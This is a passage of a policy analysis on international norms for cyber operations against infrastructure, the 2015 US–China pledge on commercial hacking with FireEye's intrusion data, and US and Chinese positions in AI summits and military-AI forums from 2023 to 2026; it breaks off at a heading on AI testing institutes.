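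The working group adopted its last report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) repeats the infrastructure norm and the limits on it, including each state's right to decide which infrastructure is critical. It also records that states had used cyber operations in several conflicts. Negotiators reached consensus partly by removing text. According to El Salvador, whose statement appears in the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), they removed the names of specific sectors that governments had accepted a year earlier, including health, energy, water and finance. They also dropped a planned group on international law, which alarmed Egypt and other Arab states.

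The great powers' statements show that their positions had changed little since 1998. Russia rejected the "automatic and unconditional application" of existing law to cyberspace and called again for a treaty. The United States welcomed the references to existing law and objected only to passages on gender and the UN's development goals. China joined Russia, Iran and eight other governments in a statement that stressed sovereignty and decisions by consensus, but submitted none of its own.

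The report created a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which meets twice a year and will review its own work every five years. The United States and Russia both had reason to be satisfied. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* counts avoiding treaty negotiations as a success. Russia, however, maintains that the body's purposes include writing binding rules, and it pressed for them at the first full session in July 2026, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

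Russia also promoted the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, and cites it as proof that new law is possible. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) sees a meeting on a possible addition to the convention, due in January 2027, as another opportunity for Russia to pursue its effort to control information.

Any government can block a decision of the Global Mechanism or exclude an outside organisation without giving a reason. Governments blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants, many of them companies and researchers whose work is dealing with cyberattacks, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Because the Mechanism is permanent, it also lacks the deadlines that used to force delegates to compromise. Its two working-level groups planned to meet for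 the first time on 7–11 December 2026. One of them, led by Australia and Egypt, will discuss new threats to critical infrastructure.

### Volt Typhoon and the Geneva exchange

While the second working group was meeting, American officials found Chinese hackers inside infrastructure in the United States. Microsoft and the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand governments first publicly accused the hackers in May 2023. Microsoft named the group Volt Typhoon. Some of the targets were on Guam, the Pacific island whose bases American forces would use in a war over Taiwan.

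In February 2024 US agencies and their allies said that the hackers had entered communications, energy, transport and water systems, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. They concluded that China was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis, mainly because the choice of targets made little sense for spying. A water utility holds few secrets that a foreign intelligence service would want. No one has reported that the hackers disrupted anything, and Cyber Daily's *China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity* (2025) describes the campaign as pre-positioning.

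China denied responsibility, and its officials usually blamed a criminal gang or said the Americans were imagining the intrusions. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had been more forthcoming in private. According to the newspaper's account, quoted in *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025), Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in the Chinese foreign ministry, indicated at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024 that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan.

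Most of the Americans in the room took the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning, but a former US official told the newspaper that they were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*). The account comes from unnamed people on the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry called it a distortion. If the Americans understood Wang correctly, China was using its access as the United States had apparently used its code in Russia's grid, to make a rival consider the consequences of intervening. Seven months later, both governments joined the consensus that reaffirmed the infrastructure norm.

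China makes similar accusations. In October 2025 its security ministry said that the US National Security Agency had broken into the centre that keeps China's standard time, and that an attack there could disrupt communications, finance and electricity. The US government did not confirm the accusation.

### Poland and Caracas

On 29 December 2025 hackers attacked about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. They damaged control equipment and cut network operators' contact with some of the farms, but did not interrupt the supply of electricity or heat. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the evidence pointed to groups linked to Russian intelligence services. Polish government specialists found links to a group that Western governments associate with Russia's domestic security agency, while the security company ESET suspected the military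 intelligence unit accused of causing the Ukrainian blackouts.

Five days later, American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Much of the city lost power, though for most residents the outage lasted only minutes. Trump said it was due to "a certain expertise that we have," and The New York Times later reported that a cyber operation had caused it.

No American president had come so close to claiming credit for a blackout. The administration's description of the raid also showed the problem with a peacetime norm. Officials called the raid a law enforcement operation, which would mean that the United States was at peace when it deliberately interrupted a public service. Calling it an armed conflict would let American lawyers argue that the grid was a military target, but the government would then have to defend the decision to start a war.

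### Whether the norm has failed

The plainest case that it has failed is that states have kept attacking infrastructure. Yet almost every accused government has a defence available.

| Operation | Government blamed | Readiest defence |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | United States and Israel | Five years before the norm; the plant did not serve the public |
| Ukrainian blackout, 2015 | Russia | Denial of involvement |
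| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia | Denial; much of the damage abroad may have been unintended |
| Code in Russia's grid, reported in 2019 | United States | No damage |
| Volt Typhoon, revealed in 2023 | China | Denial; no damage |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Russia | Denial; the public kept its power and heat |
| Caracas blackout, 2026 | United States | The laws of war applied |

Martha Finnemore, a political scientist, and Duncan Hollis, a lawyer, would judge the norm differently. *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016) argues that a norm is a shared expectation that people build up over years, rather than a text that works or fails on the day they adopt it. Violations don't prove that a norm has failed, just as murders don't prove that there is no norm against murder. Finnemore and Hollis look instead at whether others treat the conduct as wrong, and whether the offender hides it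 or makes excuses. In later work they add that public accusations can help to build a norm, because accusers use them to show other governments what they will not accept.

On 24 February 2022, an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack on the Viasat satellite network cut off internet users across Europe and disabled remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. That May, the European Union blamed Russia and said the attack went against the expectations of all UN members, including Russia. When the White House condemned the NotPetya attack in 2018, it did not mention those expectations. The European Union first imposed sanctions for cyberattacks in 2020, and its first list included the Russian unit accused of carrying out NotPetya and attacks on Ukraine's power grid.

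The norms have also given leaders something to talk about in a crisis. In May 2021 criminals based in Russia forced the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The following month President Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of the 16 sectors that Washington considered off limits to attack. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another criminal group at American request, but the cooperation ended when Russia invaded Ukraine.

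This is a real use for a norm, though a smaller one than protecting power stations. The allies could have imposed the sanctions without the UN, and Russian operations continued afterwards. Most of the joint accusations also come from the same Western governments and their partners, who have said much less about Caracas, and a norm is unlikely to become widely shared if governments apply it only to their rivals.

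### Restraint or deterrence

None of the three powers is known to have cut off another's electricity, although each has accused another of being in a position to try. Optimists attribute this restraint to a norm. Deterrence would also explain it, since each power knows that the others could retaliate, perhaps with missiles.

The choice of victims suggests that deterrence explains restraint better than a norm does. Governments carried out the most destructive known operations against Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela, which could not do comparable damage in return. A norm should protect weak countries as well as strong ones. Poland fits the pattern less well because it belongs to NATO. The attackers there may have chosen not to cause a blackout, or may have tried and failed.

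Cyberattacks may also be less useful than people feared in 1998. They take months to prepare, and the victim can often restore service within hours. Since October 2022, Russian missiles and drones have destroyed far more of Ukraine's electricity system than Russian hackers ever did. Governments have better weapons for putting power stations out of service for long periods, so the absence of a larger cyberattack does not necessarily mean that they are holding back.

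The best evidence of restraint predates the UN norm and involves a military target. In 2011 the Obama administration considered using a cyberattack to disable Libya's air defences but decided against it. According to The New York Times, officials feared setting a precedent for Russia and China. By contrast, in 2026 an American president boasted about turning off the lights in a capital city.

### What each power gave up

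The three powers have given up very little because of the norm. The United States proposed it and kept espionage, pre-positioning and wartime attacks outside its scope. Russia and China accepted it while continuing to ask for a treaty. No government is known to have closed a unit or abandoned a programme because of it, and there is no record of officials opposing it as the US Joint Chiefs opposed giving up biological weapons.

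Russian conduct did not improve after the experts' agreement in 2015. The Ukrainian blackouts and NotPetya all came within two years of it. American policy became more aggressive in 2018. China is the strongest candidate for compliance, because no government has publicly shown that China caused lasting damage to foreign infrastructure. But that was also true before 2015, so this may be another case of a state promising to do what it already intended. China's access to American utilities would matter most in a war over Taiwan, which has not happened.

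The arrests of January 2022 are the clearest change that followed pressure. Moscow made them as a favour, without accepting limits on its own forces, and its cooperation did not continue after the talks ended.

The norm probably didn't lead states to adopt pre-positioning as a substitute for attack. A state needs access to a network before it can damage it, and by some accounts American agencies were exploring Russia's grid as early as 2012. But the negotiators agreed to a norm that covers only damage, which left each power free to prepare for the attacks it had agreed to condemn.

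## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial hacking

Outside the UN talks, the United States was pressing China to stop commercial cyber espionage, or hacking to steal business secrets for the benefit of companies. On 25 September 2015, about three months after the UN experts agreed on their norms, Barack Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, promised that neither government would engage in it. This promise is easier to check than most because a security company counted Chinese intrusions before and after it.

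### How Washington got the promise

American officials thought it normal for governments to steal each other's secrets, but unfair for a government to steal from private companies to help their competitors. Few other countries recognised this distinction. It suited the United States, because American companies led in most advanced technologies and so had the most to lose from theft and the least to gain. In 2013 an American commission put the cost of all stolen intellectual property at more than $300 billion a year and attributed 50 to 80% of the theft to China, though such losses are very hard to measure.

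In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant publicly traced years of thefts from companies to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), some of the evidence came from hackers carelessly using the army's hacking network to reach their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts. The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations irresponsible.

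Obama planned to confront Xi about hacking at a summit in California in June 2013. Days beforehand, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They described American spying on a huge scale, and for a while China could easily answer any US complaint by pointing to them.

In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five PLA officers with stealing from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. The United States had never before charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. The officers were in China and unlikely ever to stand trial, so sceptics dismissed the case as publicity. China responded to the charges by suspending a working group on cyber issues that the two governments had set up the year before.

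A much larger theft came to light in June 2015. Hackers had copied about 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which held background checks on government employees, and American officials blamed China. By Washington's distinction this was ordinary espionage, and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, treated it that way in testimony to Congress. The theft still increased pressure on Obama to respond to Chinese hacking.

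In April, Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreigners who profited from stolen trade secrets. At the end of August, The Washington Post reported that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies and individuals. In mid-September, he told American executives that he wanted Beijing to understand this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset." Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit to Washington. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate, according to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*.

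### What the pledge left out

According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), the two governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property," including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors." They also agreed to help with each other's investigations, hold high-level talks twice a year and set up a hotline.

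The pledge covered only theft for commercial advantage, so it did not prohibit spying for governments, such as another theft of personnel records or the theft of a fighter design from a defence contractor. Hackers could also claim a military reason for stealing technology with civilian uses, such as satellite navigation, so an accuser would have to prove both who took a file and why. The word "knowingly" let a government disown hackers who worked for it indirectly. The pledge also covered only theft by computer, so it did not prohibit bribing an engineer to copy a file.

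In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi described a simpler promise, not to engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property for any purpose. He had also told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, kept the option of sanctions, and said the question now was, "are words followed by actions?"

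The agreement committed the United States only to continue its existing policy, as Obama told reporters that the country did not conduct economic espionage for commercial gain. Snowden's documents had shown the NSA spying on Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, but the US government maintained that it did not pass such information to American companies.

### What FireEye counted

The main evidence on Chinese conduct comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or otherwise supporting the Chinese state. It found 262 compromises between February 2013 and May 2016, 182 in American organisations' networks and 80 elsewhere. One victim was a private Chinese conglomerate. FireEye counted a compromise whenever a group entered a victim's network remotely, whether or not the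 group stole anything.

FireEye published the monthly totals only as a graph, so the numbers below are other people's readings of it. The first comes from Segal and Laskai, the second from MIT Technology Review, and the rest from *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua 2017), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis.

| Month | Active compromises | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Mandiant exposed Unit 61398 |
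| September 2013 | Just over 70 | The total peaked |
| December 2014 | About 35 | |
| August 2015 | About 15 | The press reported planned sanctions |
| September 2015 | About 10 | Obama and Xi made the pledge |
| May 2016 | About 3 | FireEye's figures ended |

The decline began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Based on these readings, about 90% of the drop from the peak had happened by September 2015.

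The monthly totals add up to far more than 262, so the graph must count a compromise in every month that it stayed active. This means it measures how many networks the groups were inside each month, not how many they had just broken into. The total would fall if companies became better at finding and expelling intruders, even if the hackers were trying as hard as before. The totals for the last few months may also be too low, because victims often take months to notice a break-in and FireEye published its report only weeks after its figures end.

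Chua thinks the pledge sped up the decline and made it steadier. Compromises fell by 57% between December 2014 and August 2015 and by 70% between September 2015 and May 2016, and the monthly totals varied much less after the pledge. But the first fall was about 20 compromises and the second about seven. When totals are that small, one or two compromises can change the percentage a lot, and the monthly count has little room to vary. The 70% figure may also be too high if FireEye had not yet discovered some of the latest compromises.

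Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, but it is hard to say whether they broke the pledge. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four companies connected with making semiconductors, but FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to take them. At a European consulting company, the files concerned technology used in American military projects. FireEye acknowledged that navigation technology could serve military or commercial purposes equally well, and that it could not tell which purpose was intended without knowing who eventually used the data.

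### What a security company can miss

FireEye mostly saw what happened to its own customers. By 2017 these included more than half of the 500 largest American companies, according to *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* (Porter, 2017). Porter, then FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, conceded that hackers might have become stealthier or turned to companies that bought no outside protection. They might also have stolen from the foreign partners of American firms.

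The figures also include spying on governments as well as companies, so a fall in the total does not prove that commercial theft fell. And they give every break-in the same weight. Segal argues in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* that damage to American economic interests is a better measure than the number of attacks, since hackers may do more harm with fewer, better-aimed thefts.

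Porter nevertheless thought it almost impossible that theft had continued on the earlier scale without any victim or security company noticing. The heads of the NSA and the CIA also said in 2016 that they were seeing less Chinese hacking, and FireEye had no commercial reason to invent a decline. That August it announced that it would lay off about 10% of its staff, and its executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity.

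Porter also cited an internal FireEye study of companies that do genetic research, a priority for China's economic planners. It found that Chinese hackers targeted these companies far less after September 2015. The study is the best evidence that the pledge itself had some effect, because much of the companies' research is plainly commercial, but outsiders cannot check its figures. Porter emphasized a rapid drop in theft after the pledge, whereas his FireEye colleague Daniel McWhorter had said in 2016 that the Chinese could accept the agreement because "they had already changed direction."

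### Why the intrusions fell

The pledge and the threat of sanctions both came too late to start the decline. The monthly total had already halved by the end of 2014, months before Obama signed the sanctions order. The threat better explains why China agreed to the pledge. It may also explain a further drop just before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged to avoid bad publicity.

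Exposure alone does not fit the timing well either. The total rose after Mandiant named Unit 61398 in February 2013 and did not peak until September. The indictment of May 2014 fits much better, because the decline began at about the same time. Mandiant had only embarrassed the army, while a criminal charge put officers at risk of arrest if they travelled abroad and showed that Washington was willing to damage relations over the issue.

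But Xi was also fighting corruption in the army in the same months. He had begun a wider campaign soon after taking power in late 2012, and in June 2014 the party expelled Xu Caihou, until recently one of China's two highest-ranking officers, for taking bribes. Some army hackers seem to have been selling their services. The 2014 indictment alleged that a state-owned company had "hired" Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018) describes hackers who used the army's equipment after work for private gain. A crackdown on moonlighting would have reduced this kind of theft whatever Washington did. James Lewis, of the think tank CSIS, told MIT Technology Review that the Chinese were honouring the agreement "because they're trying to modernize the PLA and reduce corruption."

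Nearly all of the decline came before the army's reorganisation, which many accounts also mention. The Strategic Support Force, which brought the army's cyber units together, was created on 31 December 2015. The reorganisation can have contributed to the decline only if units changed their work in anticipation of it.

Commercial theft may have fallen less than it appeared to. The Strategist reports that responsibility for it passed from the army to hackers connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, who were better at avoiding detection. Michael Chertoff, a former US homeland security secretary, guessed that the hackers had been ordered to steal only what was worth stealing and to be less obvious about it. Nobody has dated the handover precisely, so its timing can't show whether it explains part of the decline.

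Greg Austin, a scholar of Chinese cyber policy, had another reason to doubt the size of the fall. Chinese hackers used to copy everything they could reach and sort through it later, so a group looking for solar panel designs would also pick up pricing information. If they became more selective, they would seem to be doing less commercial spying even if the government's aims had not changed.

FireEye saw no sign of a coordinated change among the groups that remained active. One used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another appeared to stop attacking American organisations but kept using servers in the United States while it broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. If Beijing had ordered all its hackers to stop commercial theft, their behaviour should have changed more uniformly.

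The timing best supports the indictment and the anti-corruption campaign as explanations, but it doesn't distinguish between them. They may have reinforced each other, since Xi had more reason to discipline officers whose private business was harming relations with the United States. China is very unlikely to have been complying early, as Simmons and Hopkins say states sometimes do, because in mid-2014 there was no agreement to prepare for and China had just walked out of the working group.

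### More promises, then new accusations

China made similar promises to Britain in 2015 and later to Germany, Australia and Canada. In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that no country should "conduct or support" such theft. Their wording left out "knowingly." The high-level talks with Washington began that December, and Chua credits China with continuing to meet and making some arrests. In October 2017, under President Trump, the two governments reaffirmed the pledge.

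The next month US prosecutors charged three people connected with Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, which makes satellite navigation equipment. They alleged that the theft from Trimble took place between December 2015 and March 2016, starting within about three months of the pledge. The files concerned a product for making location data on mobile phones more accurate. The prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government, although private researchers had linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security.

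In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China "continues its policy and practice" of hacking American companies for commercial information, Asia Times reported. The office was making the legal case for tariffs, so it had a reason to be categorical. The State Department was more guarded, and that July was still only "monitoring" China's compliance (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) reported fairly limited evidence of intrusions that plainly broke the agreement's terms, and described the ambiguities in its wording as a grey zone.

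The evidence became stronger in December 2018, when prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two members of a hacking group known as APT10. The Justice Department said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security's bureau in Tianjin. The group had broken into firms that run computer networks for other businesses, which gave it a way into their clients in at least 12 countries. It was active from at least 2006 to 2018 and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018). The American and British governments said that this broke China's promises, but some of the theft did not, such as the theft of personal data on more than 100,000 US Navy personnel.

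In October 2018 prosecutors also charged Chinese intelligence officers and hackers with trying to steal jet engine technology from 13 companies. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the alleged thefts ran from January 2010 to May 2015, before the pledge, so the case is weak evidence about whether China kept it.

American accusations have continued. In July 2020 prosecutors charged two hackers, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, with hacking hundreds of targets over more than ten years, including companies working on Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. They allegedly worked with the Ministry of State Security but also stole for their own profit, as some army hackers had. In September 2025 Google reported that suspected Chinese hackers had gone undetected in the networks of American law firms and technology companies for an average of 393 days. If intrusions now commonly go unnoticed for that long,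 a count like FireEye's would miss many of them.

Estimates of the losses reveal little about how much commercial theft China carries out today. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage* (2025) put the cost to Australia at A$12.5 billion in 2023–24, but this includes spying by every country and the expense of guarding against it. Austin (2026) criticises the institute for not looking closely at how far states prioritise military secrets over purely civilian ones. He also cites two European researchers who think a country with all the blueprints for a weapon would still lack much of what it needs to build one. The United States now also complains about other matters, including the Volt Typhoon intrusions and Chinese companies' alleged copying of American AI models.

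### Whether the pledge lapsed or never bound

Segal and Laskai offered two explanations for the return of commercial hacking. China may never have meant to stop and, in their words, "just intended to stop getting caught." It was already moving the work to more skilled hackers, and it won diplomatic credit for a change it would have made anyway. Alternatively, China may have kept the promise while relations were good and dropped it when Trump imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment, because it no longer had much to gain from keeping it.

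The timing supports the view that the pledge never fully bound China. The American trade investigation began in August 2017, and the first large tariffs on Chinese goods took effect in July 2018. The alleged theft from Trimble happened while Obama was still president, and prosecutors described no pause in APT10's work after September 2015. The security company CrowdStrike also saw a significant increase in attacks in Australia in the first half of 2018, according to SecurityWeek, even though Australia was not in a trade war with China. China had given Australia a separate pledge a year earlier, although relations between the two had soured for other reasons.

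The army's retreat from commercial theft looks more durable. After 2015, most of the commercial hackers charged by American prosecutors had links to the Ministry of State Security. In 2020 prosecutors did charge four PLA officers with stealing data on about 145 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax in 2017, but personal data on that scale is probably more useful to spies than to companies.

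The trade war may still have made the hacking worse by removing a reason for caution. In 2015 China could avoid sanctions by promising to limit one kind of theft. By mid-2018 it faced tariffs over a long list of grievances. Washington demanded an end to the hacking before it would ease the trade war, but China could no longer expect that concession alone to be enough.

### How much restraint China showed

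China's leaders probably gave up little that they valued themselves. Lewis thought that less commercial hacking was no significant loss for the country but "a huge loss for individual companies and PLA units." Stopping officers from selling their services also helped Xi gain control of the army. Even so, China had for years resisted the American distinction between commercial and other spying, and accepted it only under the threat of sanctions.

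Intrusions fell well below the earlier trend, but most of the fall came before the pledge, much as von Stein found with currency restrictions. The later lapse is harder to interpret because American pressure continued under Trump, although he punished China for many things at once, whereas Obama had offered it a way to avoid punishment.

As intrusions into American companies declined, Chinese hackers focused more on political and military targets in Asia. They also continued to break into American makers of defence and dual-use technology, which the pledge arguably allowed. Other spies approached employees in person. Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, wanted GE Aviation's jet engine technology. In 2017 he began courting one of the company's engineers with a paid invitation to speak at a Chinese university. Belgian police arrested him in 2018 when he travelled to meet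 the engineer, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

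## China and the United States in international AI forums, 2023–2026

No treaty limits how capable an AI system may become. Since 2023, governments have instead agreed on voluntary statements in the summits, UN processes and networks where they discuss the risks of advanced AI. China and the United States, which build most of the world's leading models, have each endorsed some of these statements but not others.

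| Date | Text or body | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Military AI conference, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | US-led declaration on military AI | Stayed out | Wrote it |
| May 2024 | Ministers' statement, Seoul | Not named in it | Endorsed |
| September 2024 | Military AI conference, Seoul | Declined | Endorsed |
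| November 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | Not a member | Founding member |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Endorsed | Declined |
| February 2026 | Military AI conference, A Coruña | Declined | Declined |
| February 2026 | UN vote to appoint a scientific panel | For | Against |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |

China's absence from an agreement or group does not always mean that it refused. China took part in the 2024 military conference and then declined to endorse its text, but the founders of the institute network never publicly invited it to join.

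### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China over the objections of some British politicians. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists China and the United States among the 28 countries represented. The countries agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," whether deliberate or accidental, and said they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

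The countries made modest commitments to study the risks together and write their own national policies, which could differ. They encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure dangerous capabilities, but did not require any testing. China's delegate, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, stressed that countries of every size had an equal right to develop and use AI.

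The next day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, met company leaders to discuss testing models before release. Those governments later founded the network of safety institutes.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union went further. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they accepted a growing role in "promoting credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks. They also planned to define the thresholds at which those risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. The 27 countries included the United States but not China, although South Korean officials had said China would take part in the ministers' session.

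One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, was among the 16 companies that promised in Seoul to publish, before the French summit, a plan for managing severe risks. Most of the large American developers met the deadline, but Zhipu did not.

China and the United States reversed positions at the Paris summit in February 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to the presidency. China signed the closing statement, which called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe, while the United States and Britain did not (RTHK, 2025). The signatories included 58 countries, according to China Daily (2025). Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." Britain, by contrast, objected that the statement did too little about national security.

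Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said that China was willing to work with others to safeguard security and share its achievements. Signing the statement gave China a diplomatic success and required it to give up almost nothing. The statement did not include the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

A year later, in New Delhi, China and the United States again endorsed the same declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as supporters, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Some joined after the summit, since Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries at its close. In the declaration, which does not contain the word "safety", the supporters "took note" of several voluntary schemes for sharing AI tools and training workers.

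Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many people had hoped the summit would help middle-sized countries stop a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of the benefits of AI. The declaration was vague enough for the United States to endorse without changing its policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

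### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first met in The Hague in February 2023. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that 57 states endorsed the summit's "call to action," including China, the United States and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which was not invited.

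Governments that endorsed REAIM (2023) agreed to keep humans responsible for decisions made with AI, but they also acknowledged that a country slow to adopt AI might fall behind militarily. Otherwise, they mostly invited one another to share knowledge and write national strategies. A government could endorse all of this while speeding up its military AI programme.

The two powers already disagreed about where the work should continue. The United States put forward its own framework in The Hague, while China recommended going through the UN, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. The American framework was more demanding than the call to action, asking states to review the legality of AI weapons and put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses. By that November, 45 countries had joined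 but China had not, according to the newspaper's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*.

The Pentagon had already adopted much of this in its 2020 ethical principles and in a directive on autonomous weapons that it had updated a month before the conference. The United States was therefore asking others to accept limits it had already set for itself, much as it had done with biological weapons in 1971.

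At the second conference, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states supported a "blueprint for action" (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, 2024). The United States endorsed it, but China did not (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*). China objected mainly to a passage on nuclear weapons (Just Security, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*).

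The Seoul passage, which appears in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision itself. The two positions are compatible because the Seoul wording also covered actions that inform the decision, including early warning and intelligence analysis, which a military might well want AI to help with. China may also have preferred to settle nuclear questions directly with Washington instead of at a conference run by two American allies.

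The third REAIM conference met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. China declined to endorse the final document even though it does not mention nuclear weapons, so the earlier objection to nuclear language cannot explain the refusal. The United States also declined, making this the first REAIM text that neither power endorsed, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Of the 85 countries attending, only 35 signed on the day (Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45.

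The document is more practical than its predecessors, but its commitments are modest. In REAIM (2026), governments agree to "consider" assessing the risks of a system before they deploy it, to promote thorough testing, to keep records that investigators could use after an accident, and to share information where national security allows. They also agree to review the legality of new AI weapons. China must already do this as a party to a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and the United States does it as a matter of policy. Neither power would have had to give up a weapon, so both probably refused more because of their opinion of the forum than because complying would have been difficult.

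The change of government is enough to explain the American shift. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, warning of a regime that would impose "centralized control over a critical technology" and over American soldiers. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and allowed the armed forces to use AI for any lawful purpose. According to Just Security, the American declaration of 2023, under which states had formed working groups and held a first full meeting, stopped functioning when Trump returned to office.

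Nuclear-armed states generally dislike limits on using AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that all of them either voted against a 2025 UN resolution on the risks of this use or abstained.

### At the United Nations

In 2024 China and the United States each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI. Each government supported the other's resolution, although people often describe the two texts as rivals. The American resolution, adopted in March, encouraged "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. The Chinese resolution followed in July and called on richer countries to help poorer ones acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. It also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that Chinese diplomats could cite against American export controls. Neither resolution was binding, and both left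 out military uses.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two permanent processes. A scientific panel of 40 experts summarises the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, and governments discuss policy at an annual Global Dialogue. The United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, while China and most American allies voted in favour. Although the panel cannot inspect laboratories or set rules, the United States considered it an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel nevertheless includes experts from both the United States and China.

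The UN became more divided that November, when a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). More governments joined it in objecting this time. The European Union thought the text would prejudge a separate UN process, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure.

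China was not a co-sponsor. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. China had often let Russia lead in the UN's cyber talks too. The vote is therefore better evidence of how divided governments are over the UN's role than of what China would accept.

### The institutes that test AI

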